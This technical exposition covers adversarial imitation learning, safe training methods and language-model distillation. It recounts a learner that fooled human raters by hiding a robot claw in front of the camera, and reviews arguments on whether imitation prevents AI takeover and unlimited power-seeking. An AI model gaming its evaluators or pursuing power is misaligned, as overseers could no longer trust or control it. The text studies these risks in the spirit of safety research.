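A discriminator can distinguish the learner from the expert by details that have nothing to do with the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) documented this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block. People controlled the arm remotely to record 100 demonstrations, and the learner received camera images and sensor readings. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 out of a possible 200 when the red block was alone, but only about 30 when two other blocks lay nearby.

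In experiments by Żołna and colleagues, GAIL's discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. The learner's episodes began with the blocks elsewhere, so the discriminator could tell them from the demonstrations whatever the arm did. GAIL did much better when the learner's training episodes started from the demonstrated positions. The researchers also recorded 25 new demonstrations and found that the discriminator classified them as learner data.

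This problem can get worse as the learner improves. Early in training, the discriminator can identify the learner by its clumsy movements. Once the learner moves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain, and the discriminator comes to depend on them. On a real robot, scratches and wear could be such differences. Żołna and colleagues mimicked this by changing the colour of the gripper, which also reduced GAIL's score. Cloning did about as well with the extra blocks as without them.

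TRAIL, a proposed solution, uses the first ten images of each episode, which show almost nothing of the task. Whenever the discriminator can distinguish expert from learner in these images better than chance, training reduces its ability to do so. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks present.

Żołna and colleagues also tried a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's images and 0 for the learner's, which is close to SQIL's reward. The learner trained with it earned about half of TRAIL's score with the red block alone and failed when the other blocks were present. SQIL may therefore have a similar weakness, although this learner used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from SQIL's.

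In these experiments, the discriminator distinguished the learner from the expert, but the learner's reward contained almost no information about its actions. On a real robot, this could prolong the dangerous early stage of training, because clumsy and skilful movements would earn nearly the same reward.

A learner can also earn a high reward without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 project in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. They saw the claw from only one angle, and the learner learned to place it between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The reward in that project came from human judgements rather than a GAIL discriminator, but a trained classifier can make the same kind of mistake. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains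 that a policy can reach states that are unlike the classifier's training data and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes.

*SERL* (2024), a paper on software for robot learning, describes correcting false successes by adding every state the policy visits to the classifier's training data as a negative example and updating the classifier after each round. GAIL's discriminator already trains on new rollouts in each round, so a false success should stop earning a high reward once the discriminator has learned from it. This protection depends on the discriminator using relevant features. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that if the discriminator relies on irrelevant features, the policy may settle into states that do not correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

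### The risk that cloning postpones

A cloned policy causes no crashes during training, but it may crash more often in use. If the learner has n training episodes with a crash rate p, and its finished policy crashes less often than the clone by Δ per episode, the number of deployed episodes needed to make up for the training crashes is

$$N=\frac{n\,p}{\Delta}.$$

In an invented example, 10,000 training episodes with an average crash rate of 20 per cent cause 2,000 crashes. If the finished policy's crash rate is 0.1 percentage points lower than the clone's, it prevents one crash in every 1,000 deployed episodes. It would therefore take 2 million deployed episodes to prevent as many crashes as training caused.

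With a simulator, the crashes during training harm no one, but the policy will usually still need some practice in the real environment. Suppose this takes 500 real episodes with a crash rate of 2 per cent. The comparison then depends on how accurate the simulator is:

| Training | Real training crashes | Reduction in crash rate (percentage points) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,000,000 episodes |
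| All real, larger benefit | 2,000 | 1 | 200,000 episodes |
| Simulator, then real practice | 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 episodes |
| Less accurate simulator, then real practice | 10 | 0.05 | 20,000 episodes |
| Misleading simulator, then real practice | 10 | −0.1 | Never |

A simulator can reduce the break-even point by a factor of 200, but only if what the learner practises there also works in reality. In the last row, the learner has adapted to simulated traffic that does not behave like real traffic, and it crashes more often than the clone.

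The size of Δ depends mainly on how often the policy meets unfamiliar states. In Lunar Lander, SQIL landed successfully from the unfamiliar start in 89 per cent of episodes and cloning in 7 per cent. Ignoring the small difference between the methods from the usual start, SQIL would have an overall advantage of 0.1 percentage points if about one in 820 deployed episodes began from the unfamiliar start. This estimate favours SQIL because it had trained from that position.

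The formula treats all crashes as equally harmful. If training takes place at low speed on a closed track, and each crash does a hundredth of the damage of one in traffic, the 2,000 training crashes count as 20 and the break-even point falls to 20,000 episodes. Cloning may also involve some risk before deployment, since a careful engineer would test the policy with rollouts. But the engineer could add new demonstrations after the clone's first crashes, which would reduce Δ and postpone the break-even point.

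### Is imitation safer than reinforcement learning?

A related question in AI alignment is whether much more capable systems would be safer if they were trained to imitate people rather than to maximise a reward. Paul Christiano explains the appeal of imitation in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. An AI system that predicts what its user would do, and then does it, "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not try to take over the world unless its user would. This argument does not require anyone to define harm.

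Christiano nevertheless thinks the idea has a serious flaw. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds in 95 per cent of attempts, and the pile collapses in the other 5 per cent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly.

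GAIL's objective has the same flaw here. If each attempt counts as a single action, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1.19 for a robot that always fails and 1.39 for one that always succeeds, but slowly. Rollouts helped the car that could not distinguish two bends, but they do not help with the blocks, because failure is the only outcome the robot and the person share.

Christiano concludes that an imperfect imitator is not guaranteed to do only what its user would do. He thinks a sensible alternative is to maximise either an inferred reward or a person's rating of how well the system reproduced the intended behaviour, but he would still like to avoid some of the problems that maximisation brings.

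David Krueger raised a different concern in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Human decisions often result from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well may learn to plan, though it is unlikely to learn exactly the same process. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead or want only a limited amount of something, while the model may learn to plan without those limits. Such a planner could seek power or resources because they are useful for almost any goal. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. He noted that the errors might be harmless, or that designers could choose models less likely to learn planning.

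Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most detailed reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow human extinction if they had such control. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. An advanced learner trained to predict human actions should therefore move away from such behaviour.

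In response to Krueger's argument, Cohen and Hutter accept that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would". But the learner has to explain all of its data, and people do not take over the world to make sure a task succeeds. A model clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning. Using human plans in most situations and unlimited ones in a few would make the model more complicated.

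This reply is strong for situations that resemble the training data. It is weaker for a system with far more power than any person in the data, because the data has no examples of people with that power. The system's behaviour would then depend on how it generalises, as with the cloned car on the shoulder. Cohen and Hutter's argument also applies only if the learner imitates well, so it does not cover a half-trained one.

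Their conclusion applies to supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning. They consider reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners much more dangerous, because training makes these systems as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. GAIL and SQIL fall between the two because they reward resemblance to the expert but use reinforcement learning to maximise that reward over time.

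The best argument for treating GAIL and SQIL as imitators is that they are still trained to match the expert's behaviour. If a GAIL learner took control of its surroundings in a way no expert would, a good discriminator would detect this, and the learner's reward would fall to zero for as long as the behaviour continued.

GAIL and SQIL add up rewards over time, so they can favour harmful actions that lead back to expert-like behaviour. Suppose a car has strayed onto a side road, where every step earns 0. It can get back by a long, harmless route or by a short one through someone's garden, where each step also earns 0. The short route has the higher return because the car resembles the expert again sooner. Training therefore favours driving through the garden, although the expert would never do so. The same ability to plan a way back gives GAIL and SQIL their advantage over behavioural cloning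 in unfamiliar states.

Designers sometimes train a system on a reward while penalising it for departing from an imitator, usually in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the imitator's policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, warn that even a reward that is rarely wrong can lead to very bad states. They also found that the penalty does not reliably control an advanced system when the imitator is a Bayesian model, which weighs many possible explanations of the trusted person's behaviour.

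Uncertainty can weaken the penalty. If a trusted person would never take a certain action, a system that takes it has an infinite divergence from that person's policy. But an imitator that is unsure what the person would do might give the action a probability of 1 per cent. The divergence from the imitator's policy for always taking the action is then only log 100, or about 4.6, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Cohen and colleagues propose, as a theoretical alternative, replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that doubt about what the trusted person would do counts against an action.

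## Ways to need fewer rollouts or make them safer

The harm a learner can do during training depends on how many steps it takes in the real environment and how dangerous each step is. Some methods reduce the number of real steps, while others restrict what the learner can do at each one.

### How many steps GAIL takes

Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL uses expert data efficiently but environment steps inefficiently. It needed about as many steps as reinforcement learning with the true reward. Multiplying the number of training rounds by the steps in each round gives these totals:

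| Task | Rounds | Steps per round | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, Acrobot, Mountain Car | 300 | 5,000 | 1.5 million |
| Reacher | 200 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant | 500 | 50,000 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 1,500 | 50,000 | 75 million |

At 20 steps per second, a real robot would take about 14 days to run 25 million steps and 43 days to run 75 million, not counting resets. With four HalfCheetah recordings, GAIL had about 200 demonstrated state-action pairs and took 125,000 environment steps per pair.

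### Reusing old rollouts

GAIL discards its rollouts after each round. In Discriminator-Actor-Critic, Kostrikov and colleagues keep every transition in a replay buffer, as SQIL does. The discriminator learns to distinguish the buffer from the demonstrations, and an off-policy algorithm trains the policy on the same buffer. They report that this reduced environment steps by a factor of 10 on average.

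In principle, the program should weight each old transition by how likely the current policy is to produce it. Kostrikov and colleagues leave out the weights, so the discriminator compares the expert with an average of past policies. On the toy road, suppose half of the buffer comes from a policy that spent 8.3 per cent of its time on the shoulder, and half from the current policy, which spends 1.9 per cent there. The expert spends about 1 per cent. With the best discriminator, GAIL's reward is then 0.54 higher on the road than on the shoulder, whereas with fresh data alone the difference would be 0.29. The old data exaggerate the penalty for the shoulder but still steer the learner towards the road.

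A tenfold reduction would cut HalfCheetah's 25 million steps to 2.5 million, or about 35 hours at 20 steps per second. The first policy is no safer, because the buffer starts empty and the learner still begins with random weights.

### Starting from a cloned policy

Cloning can replace the random starting policy without any environment steps, but Orsini and colleagues found that adversarial training usually makes the cloned policy worse at first. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the reward, which still starts from random weights.

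In the algorithm they analyse, each policy update has the form

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)},$$

where η is the step size. Suppose a cloned policy steers straight on the toy road with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01. An untrained reward happens to score the shoulder 0.5 higher than the road, and over ten remaining steps this gives steering right an advantage of 5 in Q. With η = 1, a single update lowers the probability of steering straight to 0.40. The update has worked correctly, but it has optimised a meaningless reward.

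Xu and colleagues' bound on the final loss contains a term for the policy's initial error and another for the reward's. If J_r is the expected return under reward r, r* is the true reward, and r₁ and π₁ are the initial reward and policy, the reward term after K rounds is

$$\frac1K\Big[\big(J_{r^*}(\pi_E)-J_{r^*}(\pi_1)\big)-\big(J_{r_1}(\pi_E)-J_{r_1}(\pi_1)\big)\Big].$$

Cloning reduces the policy term but does not make r₁ resemble r*. The reward term shrinks as K grows, so it is most harmful early in training.

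Their solution, CoPT-AIL, uses the cloned policy to initialise the reward as well, setting r₁(s,a) = log π₁(a|s). An action that the clone chooses with probability 0.99 earns −0.01, and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.6. The justification assumes that the expert follows the soft policy for the true reward, in which case

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=r^*(s,a)-V(s)+\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The V terms cancel along an episode except at the start state, where they are the same for every policy. Any two policies therefore differ in return by the same amount under log π_E as under r*, although the two rewards may look quite different.

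Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks, with 10 to 20 expert episodes per task and three training runs per method. They show the savings only as learning curves. CoPT-AIL came close to the expert in significantly fewer steps than earlier methods on four tasks, and was at least as fast as them on the other four. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining, and was unstable on two tasks. On Walker Stand, pretraining the reward reduced the bracketed error above from 56.8 to 1.5 per step of the episode. OLLIE, one of the competing methods, might have done better with the additional non-expert data it was designed to use, which Xu and colleagues withheld so that all methods had the same information.

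The theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, and its bound on the reward error is multiplied by a factor C, the largest ratio of the clone's chance of being in any state at any step to the expert's. On the toy road with gusts, the expert is on the shoulder about 1 per cent of the time. A clone that never steers back has a 63 per cent chance of being there after 100 steps, so C is at least 64. If the expert never visits the shoulder and the clone does, C is infinite. Xu and colleagues argue that the clone's compounding errors do little harm to the reward, because the program evaluates it one step at a time. This is convincing near the demonstrations, but if they don't include the shoulder, the clone's probabilities there are arbitrary, and so is a reward made from them. Joint pretraining therefore gives a better start where cloning already works, but the learner still has to discover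 recoveries by acting. The experiments did not count accidents.

### Practising in a learned model

A learner can also use its real steps to train a model that predicts the next state, then practise in that model. Ho and Ermon expected model-based methods to need fewer environment steps than GAIL. They mention guided cost learning, an earlier method that is more efficient but requires that the dynamics be well described by linear models, which it fits repeatedly. Li and colleagues report that a practical version of their model-based method, MB-AIL, matched or beat the sample efficiency of existing methods.

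Training searches for the policy that scores best in the model, so it can select a policy whose high score comes from a model error. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can drive straight through a ditch, a policy that cuts across the ditch may score well in the model but fail on the real car. Small errors can also mislead the search when it compares many plans. Suppose a learner compares 100 plans that are all really worth 80, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 90, although its real value is still 80.

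Errors also accumulate over a long imagined rollout. If each prediction has a 1 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, about 63 per cent of 100-step rollouts contain at least one such error, compared with about 5 per cent of five-step rollouts. Engineers therefore often start short imagined rollouts from states the robot has really visited, and avoid states where several separately trained models disagree.

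MB-AIL's theoretical version does the reverse by planning with the most promising model that still fits its data. This is efficient because the next real rollout either achieves the predicted return or provides evidence against the model. But it is risky on a physical robot, because the algorithm chooses steps for what they reveal, so fewer steps do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. If no recorded transition rules out a safe path through the ditch, for example, the algorithm may send the car there.

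### Simulators and the gap to reality

An engineer who can write a simulator may be able to run all of the training rollouts in it instead of on the robot. The remaining risk comes when the policy first acts in the real world, and it depends on how the simulator differs from reality. There is little published evidence on how large the gap between simulation and reality is for adversarial imitation.

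In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recorded a few position-only demonstrations in the real world, trained in a simulator with randomly placed obstacles, and then ran the result on a real robot without further training. Their baselines were GAIL and MPAIL, a method that plans each action with a predictive model. MPAIL had earned the highest average reward of the six methods tested in a separate simulated maze. On the robot, neither baseline reached the goal in any of its 20 trials. GAIL collided with an obstacle in ten trials and MPAIL in six.

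The real obstacle layouts were new to the policies, so the failures reflect both the unfamiliar layouts and the differences between simulator and reality. Even so, they show that a simulated score alone is not enough to decide whether a policy is safe to run.

### Matching the expert from fixed data

Another group of methods tries to match the expert's occupancy measure without any rollouts. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson did this in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), which introduced ValueDICE. Its main tool is the identity

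$$\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}\big[\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\nu(s',a')\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big],$$

where ν is any function of state and action, the learner's policy chooses a₀ and a′, and ρ_π is scaled to sum to 1. The left side is an average over the learner's own behaviour, which normally requires rollouts. The right side needs only start states and the current policy. By writing the comparison between learner and expert in terms of ν, ValueDICE obtains an objective that a program can estimate from the demonstrations.

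The identity does not provide the missing information about the environment. The demonstrations constrain ν only at recorded transitions, so its values on an unrecorded shoulder depend on how the network generalises. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound also applies, so without rollouts or known dynamics, no method can improve on cloning in the worst case.

The offline version of IQ-Learn makes the connection with cloning explicit. Without rollouts, the batch used to estimate the start-state term has to come entirely from the expert. Since R_Q = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], the terms in V(s′) cancel and the objective becomes

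$$\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\Big[R_Q-\frac{1}{4\alpha}R_Q^2\Big]-\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big]=\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\Big[\log\pi(a\mid s)-\frac{1}{4\alpha}R_Q^2\Big].$$

The first term on the right is the cloning objective, and the second is a penalty on implied rewards, computed only at demonstrated transitions. The penalty may help the network generalise by making the Q values of successive states consistent, but it contains no information about what happens after an action the expert did not take.

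Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson reported that ValueDICE beat behavioural cloning when both learned from fixed data. *Rethinking ValueDICE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) disputed that matching explained the result. It showed that ValueDICE can reduce to cloning in this setting, and that cloning with weight decay also came close to the expert. ValueDICE's advantage also disappeared when the recordings were thinned. These results suggest that the original comparison measured the effect of regularisation on a small dataset. An offline matching method should therefore have to beat a well-regularised clone before anyone attributes its performance to matching.

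Another way to get more from fixed data is to copy the derivatives of the expert's policy, which describe how its actions change with the state, as well as the actions themselves. If the expert would steer two degrees further left for every ten centimetres the car drifts right, a learner that matches this slope can correct small drifts even if every recorded state is in the middle of the road. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) builds on this method by adding a safety term to the training loss and a separate controller that compensates for disturbances during operation. The approach needs no trial and error, but it requires an approximate model of the dynamics and access to the expert's derivatives, which a planning program can supply but a human driver cannot. The paper tests it on a simulated drone.

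### Barrier functions

When a learner has to act in the real environment, engineers can try to keep it away from dangerous states. RAIL reduces the risk of bad episodes only in the finished policy, whereas a *control barrier function* can restrict each step. It is a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and it limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary. In a simple version, every action must satisfy

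$$h(s')\ge 0.8\,h(s).$$

If h is the car's distance in metres from the edge of a ditch, a car one metre away may move to 0.8 metres, then 0.64, without ever reaching the edge. If the car is past the edge, so that h is negative, the same rule makes it move back. The guarantee holds only if every safe state has an action that satisfies the rule and the dynamics model is good enough to identify that action.

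Designing h by hand is difficult for complicated robots, so Vishwakarma and colleagues learn it as part of adversarial imitation. Their discriminator scores a transition by h(s′) − h(s) plus an allowance that depends on h(s), so a transition scores highly if it satisfies the barrier rule by a wide margin. Training raises the score on expert transitions and lowers it on the learner's. An extra loss pushes h above zero in the expert's states and below zero in the learner's. The policy or planner then uses the score as its reward.

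No one has to label dangerous states, but the method assumes that all expert data are safe and all learner data are unsafe. The second assumption is false for a harmless detour, and it becomes less accurate as the learner improves. Suppose the extra loss penalises h for being below δ in expert states and above −δ in learner states. At a state that both visit equally often, the two penalties have the same sum for every h between −δ and δ, so the loss no longer determines whether the state counts as safe. Keeping old rollouts in the replay buffer helps because they include early collisions. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the learned barrier can be too cautious when the expert shows only a few of the safe ways to do a task.

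In their simulated maze test, each method had five training runs. The hardware results are out of 20 trials.

| Method | Collisions in simulation | Collisions on the robot | Goals reached on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 | 0 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 | 0 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 | 13 |

With the barrier, the robot had no collisions in any recorded test. For GAIL, this was partly because the robot hardly ever completed the task. Twenty trials are also few, since a policy that collides in 10 per cent of trials would have a 12 per cent chance of no collisions in all twenty.

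These results describe trained policies. During training, the collision rate fell faster with the barrier, but the total number of collisions kept rising. This is unavoidable when h starts from random weights and learns about obstacles from the learner's own contact with them. The formal guarantee also does not apply, because training encourages the barrier rule only on sampled transitions and does not verify it everywhere. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest combining the learned barrier with one that engineers already know, which could protect the learner from the first step, but they did not test this.

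### Projecting actions onto a known safe set

If engineers can calculate which actions are safe, they can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The calculation has to look ahead. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, hasn't crashed yet, but if it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. A state is therefore safe only if some sequence of actions from it avoids violations forever.

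A filter that does this while the system runs can protect a learner during and after training, if the dynamics model is accurate and the system starts in a safe state. But the guarantee does not hold when the policy runs without the filter. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, try to build the correction into the policy so that it no longer needs the filter. After each cloning step, they compute the nearest safe action for each training state and take several more steps to move the network's outputs towards those actions.

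Under certain assumptions, the network's actions become safe at the training states as training continues. The guarantee does not cover states outside the data, so it does not by itself make a whole episode safe. It also requires each update to move the actions consistently towards the safe set.

The method was tested on a simulated racing car, with a planning program as the expert. The expert itself often left the permitted part of the track.

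| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 26% | 5.171 |
| Expert with a filter while driving | 0% | 5.219 |
| Cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Cloning with the best safety penalty | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Cloning with projection steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Safe demonstrations alone were not enough, since the clone of the filtered expert still left the track in 6.7 per cent of episodes. Projection steps did much better, mainly because they led to safer training data. Cao and Borrelli collected demonstrations with DAgger, and a safer early policy visited states with safer expert labels. An ordinary clone trained from scratch on data from a run with projection steps violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for one trained on data from a run without them. The theory behind projection steps does not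 explain the improvement, because its conditions did not hold. Only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states used in these steps needed a correction, and about nine-tenths of the resulting change in the network's output fell on states that needed none.

This is supervised learning with expert queries, so the result does not show that projection steps would work with GAIL or SQIL. Before the 90th of 300 training rounds, the policy also violated the limits in nearly every test episode when it drove alone. A more direct approach for GAIL or SQIL would be to keep the filter on during rollouts and record the actions the robot actually carried out.

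### Human takeover

When nobody can calculate the safe set, a person can supervise the learner instead. HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets a human driver take over whenever the learner seems to be entering a dangerous state. The program adds the driver's corrections to the training data as demonstrations of recovery. Unlike ordinary DAgger, HG-DAgger does not require the driver to specify the right action while the learner is in control.

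A driver supervising the learner has to recognise danger early enough to act. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle travels 20 metres during a one-second reaction. Supervision can protect the learner from the first step onward, but it gives no mathematical guarantee. It would also require a person to stay alert for 347 hours to cover 25 million steps at 20 per second.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to reduce this labour in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched a reinforcement learning agent play Atari games for about four hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and a classifier then learned to do the blocking. This prevented every catastrophe when the dangerous situations were simple. In a harder case it only reduced the number of catastrophes, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. The researchers concluded that the approach would take an unrealistic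 amount of human work in more complex environments.

### Imitators that ask when they are uncertain

A person watching the learner may not notice that it is unsure. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator instead decides when to hand control to the demonstrator. The setting has no resets, even during training, so an early mistake could have permanent consequences.

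The imitator begins with a list of policies the demonstrator might be following and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it keeps the policies that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

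Suppose three plausible policies steer left at a fork with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and right otherwise. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, so it steers left 70 per cent of the time, steers right 10 per cent of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20 per cent. If later evidence leaves only policies that steer left with probability 0.90 or 0.88, it asks 2 per cent of the time. If even one plausible policy would never take an action, the imitator never takes it on its own.

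This gives a limit on harm. While the demonstrator's true policy π_E remains on the plausible list, the imitator on its own never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would. Including the steps on which the demonstrator acts, the probability of action a is at most (1 + θ)π_E(a|s), where θ is the probability of asking. Over an episode, these factors multiply:

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B)\le P_{\text{demonstrator}}(B)\times\max\prod_t(1+\theta_t),$$

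where B is any event and the maximum is over possible histories. If the θ values never add up to more than 5, an event with a one in a million chance under the demonstrator has at most about a 0.015 per cent chance under the imitator. An event that the demonstrator would never cause has a probability of zero. No one has to define harm in advance, and the limit applies while the imitator is still learning.

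The imitator keeps every policy whose current probability is at least a threshold α, so bad luck can make it drop the true policy. The chance of this ever happening is at most α/w, where w is the true policy's prior probability. A lower threshold is safer but leads to more questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is finite, with a bound of order |A|/(α³w), where |A| is the number of actions. Questions therefore become rare eventually. But with three actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the bound is about 30 million, which doesn't rule out a question at every one of the first 30 million steps.

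The risk can also grow even when the sum of cubes is finite. If θ falls as 1/√t, the sum of the cubes stays below 3, but the θ values add up to about 199 over 10,000 steps. The limit on harm is then informative only for events that the demonstrator would almost never cause.

The proof requires the true policy to be on the initial list and the demonstrator to be immediately available for as long as the imitator runs. Keeping exact probabilities for a rich list of policies also takes far too much computation to be practical. Engineers could approximate the list with several separately trained networks and have the imitator ask for help when they disagree, but the guarantee would no longer hold, because all the networks might make the same mistake on the shoulder.

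## The same choice in training language models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Engineers first train it on a very large body of text and then, in *supervised fine-tuning*, on prompts paired with good answers. Both stages are behavioural cloning, since the model learns to predict the next token of text that someone else wrote, usually with the logarithmic loss. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat writing as a Markov decision process, so the terms used for driving carry over:

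| Term | Meaning for a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition | The program adds the token to the end of the text |
| Demonstration | A prompt with the expert's answer |
| Rollout | An answer that the learner writes itself |
| Horizon | The number of tokens in the answer |

When the expert is a stronger model, engineers call it the *teacher*, the learner the *student* and the training *distillation*.

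### What the student's own text can add

On the toy road, the learner had to try steering left to find out that it leads back from the shoulder. A language model doesn't have to discover the effects of its actions this way, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. Its rollouts also affect nothing outside the computer, as long as it only writes text.

Errors can still compound, because a cloned model learns to continue the expert's text but in use continues its own, including any wrong intermediate results. Rollouts show which of these mistakes the model makes, but they are useful only if something can judge what the model wrote.

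Recovery is also harder than in driving, because a language model cannot delete a token. It can write that its last line was wrong and correct it, which may save the final answer, but the full text will still differ from the expert's. Wulfmeier and colleagues think this limits what a language model can gain from its own rollouts. SequenceMatch, an earlier method based on IQ-Learn, avoids this problem by adding a "backward" token that lets the model change a token it has already chosen.

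### A teacher that scores the student's answers

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. One common version lowers

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where s_t is the prompt and the part of the student's answer y before token t. Suppose the student has written "7 + 8 =" and gives 15 a probability of 0.7 and 16 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence at that point is 0.78, nearly all of it due to the 16, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. Other versions swap the two policies inside the divergence.

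Getting the teacher's probabilities means querying an expert, so on-policy distillation is related to DAgger, not GAIL. But companies that sell access to a model often provide only its text. For this *black-box* case, *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the teacher's answers as the de facto baseline.

### A discriminator for whole answers

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, apply GAIL's idea to the black-box case. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the discriminator is itself a language model. It reads a prompt and a complete answer and gives the answer a score D. Its loss is

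$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_E)-D(y)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where y_E is the teacher's answer and y is the student's answer to the same prompt. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the teacher's is higher by 2.

The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator's score for each answer is the reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score, divides the result by their standard deviation, and makes the answers with above-average scores more probable. The discriminator then trains on the same answers. GAIL usually gives a reward at each step, so a longer answer would receive more rewards, but here each answer gets a single score whatever its length.

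GAD is closest to AIRL among the variants of GAIL. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score is

$$D(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where x is the prompt. This is AIRL's reward applied to whole answers, plus a constant for each prompt that GRPO removes when it subtracts the average.

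### GAD compared with fine-tuning

Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and collected its answers to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The fine-tuned students trained on these answers for three epochs, or passes through the data. The GAD students had one epoch of fine-tuning, during which the discriminator also trained, and then two of adversarial training. GPT-4o evaluated the students by writing a reference answer to each test prompt and scoring the student's answer against it. The table gives the scores on LMSYS prompts, where the teacher scored 51.7, and the average over three other test sets, where the teacher scored 49.8.

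| Student | LMSYS: before | Fine-tuned | GAD | Other sets: before | Fine-tuned | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

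GAD beat fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.6 points on LMSYS and by 1.1 to 1.9 on the other datasets, where fine-tuning hardly improved the Qwen students. In nearly all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30 per cent of the time.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean better imitation. On LMSYS, the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens and those of the fine-tuned students 318 to 329, but the GAD students' answers averaged 372 to 439. The fine-tuned 14-billion student also shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did. Chi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned students memorise local wording while GAD students pick up the teacher's general style. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have scored longer answers higher, since its instructions asked it to consider the level of detail. Comparing answers of equal length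 would help settle this. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each student to keep partly by its GPT-4o score, which may inflate the results.

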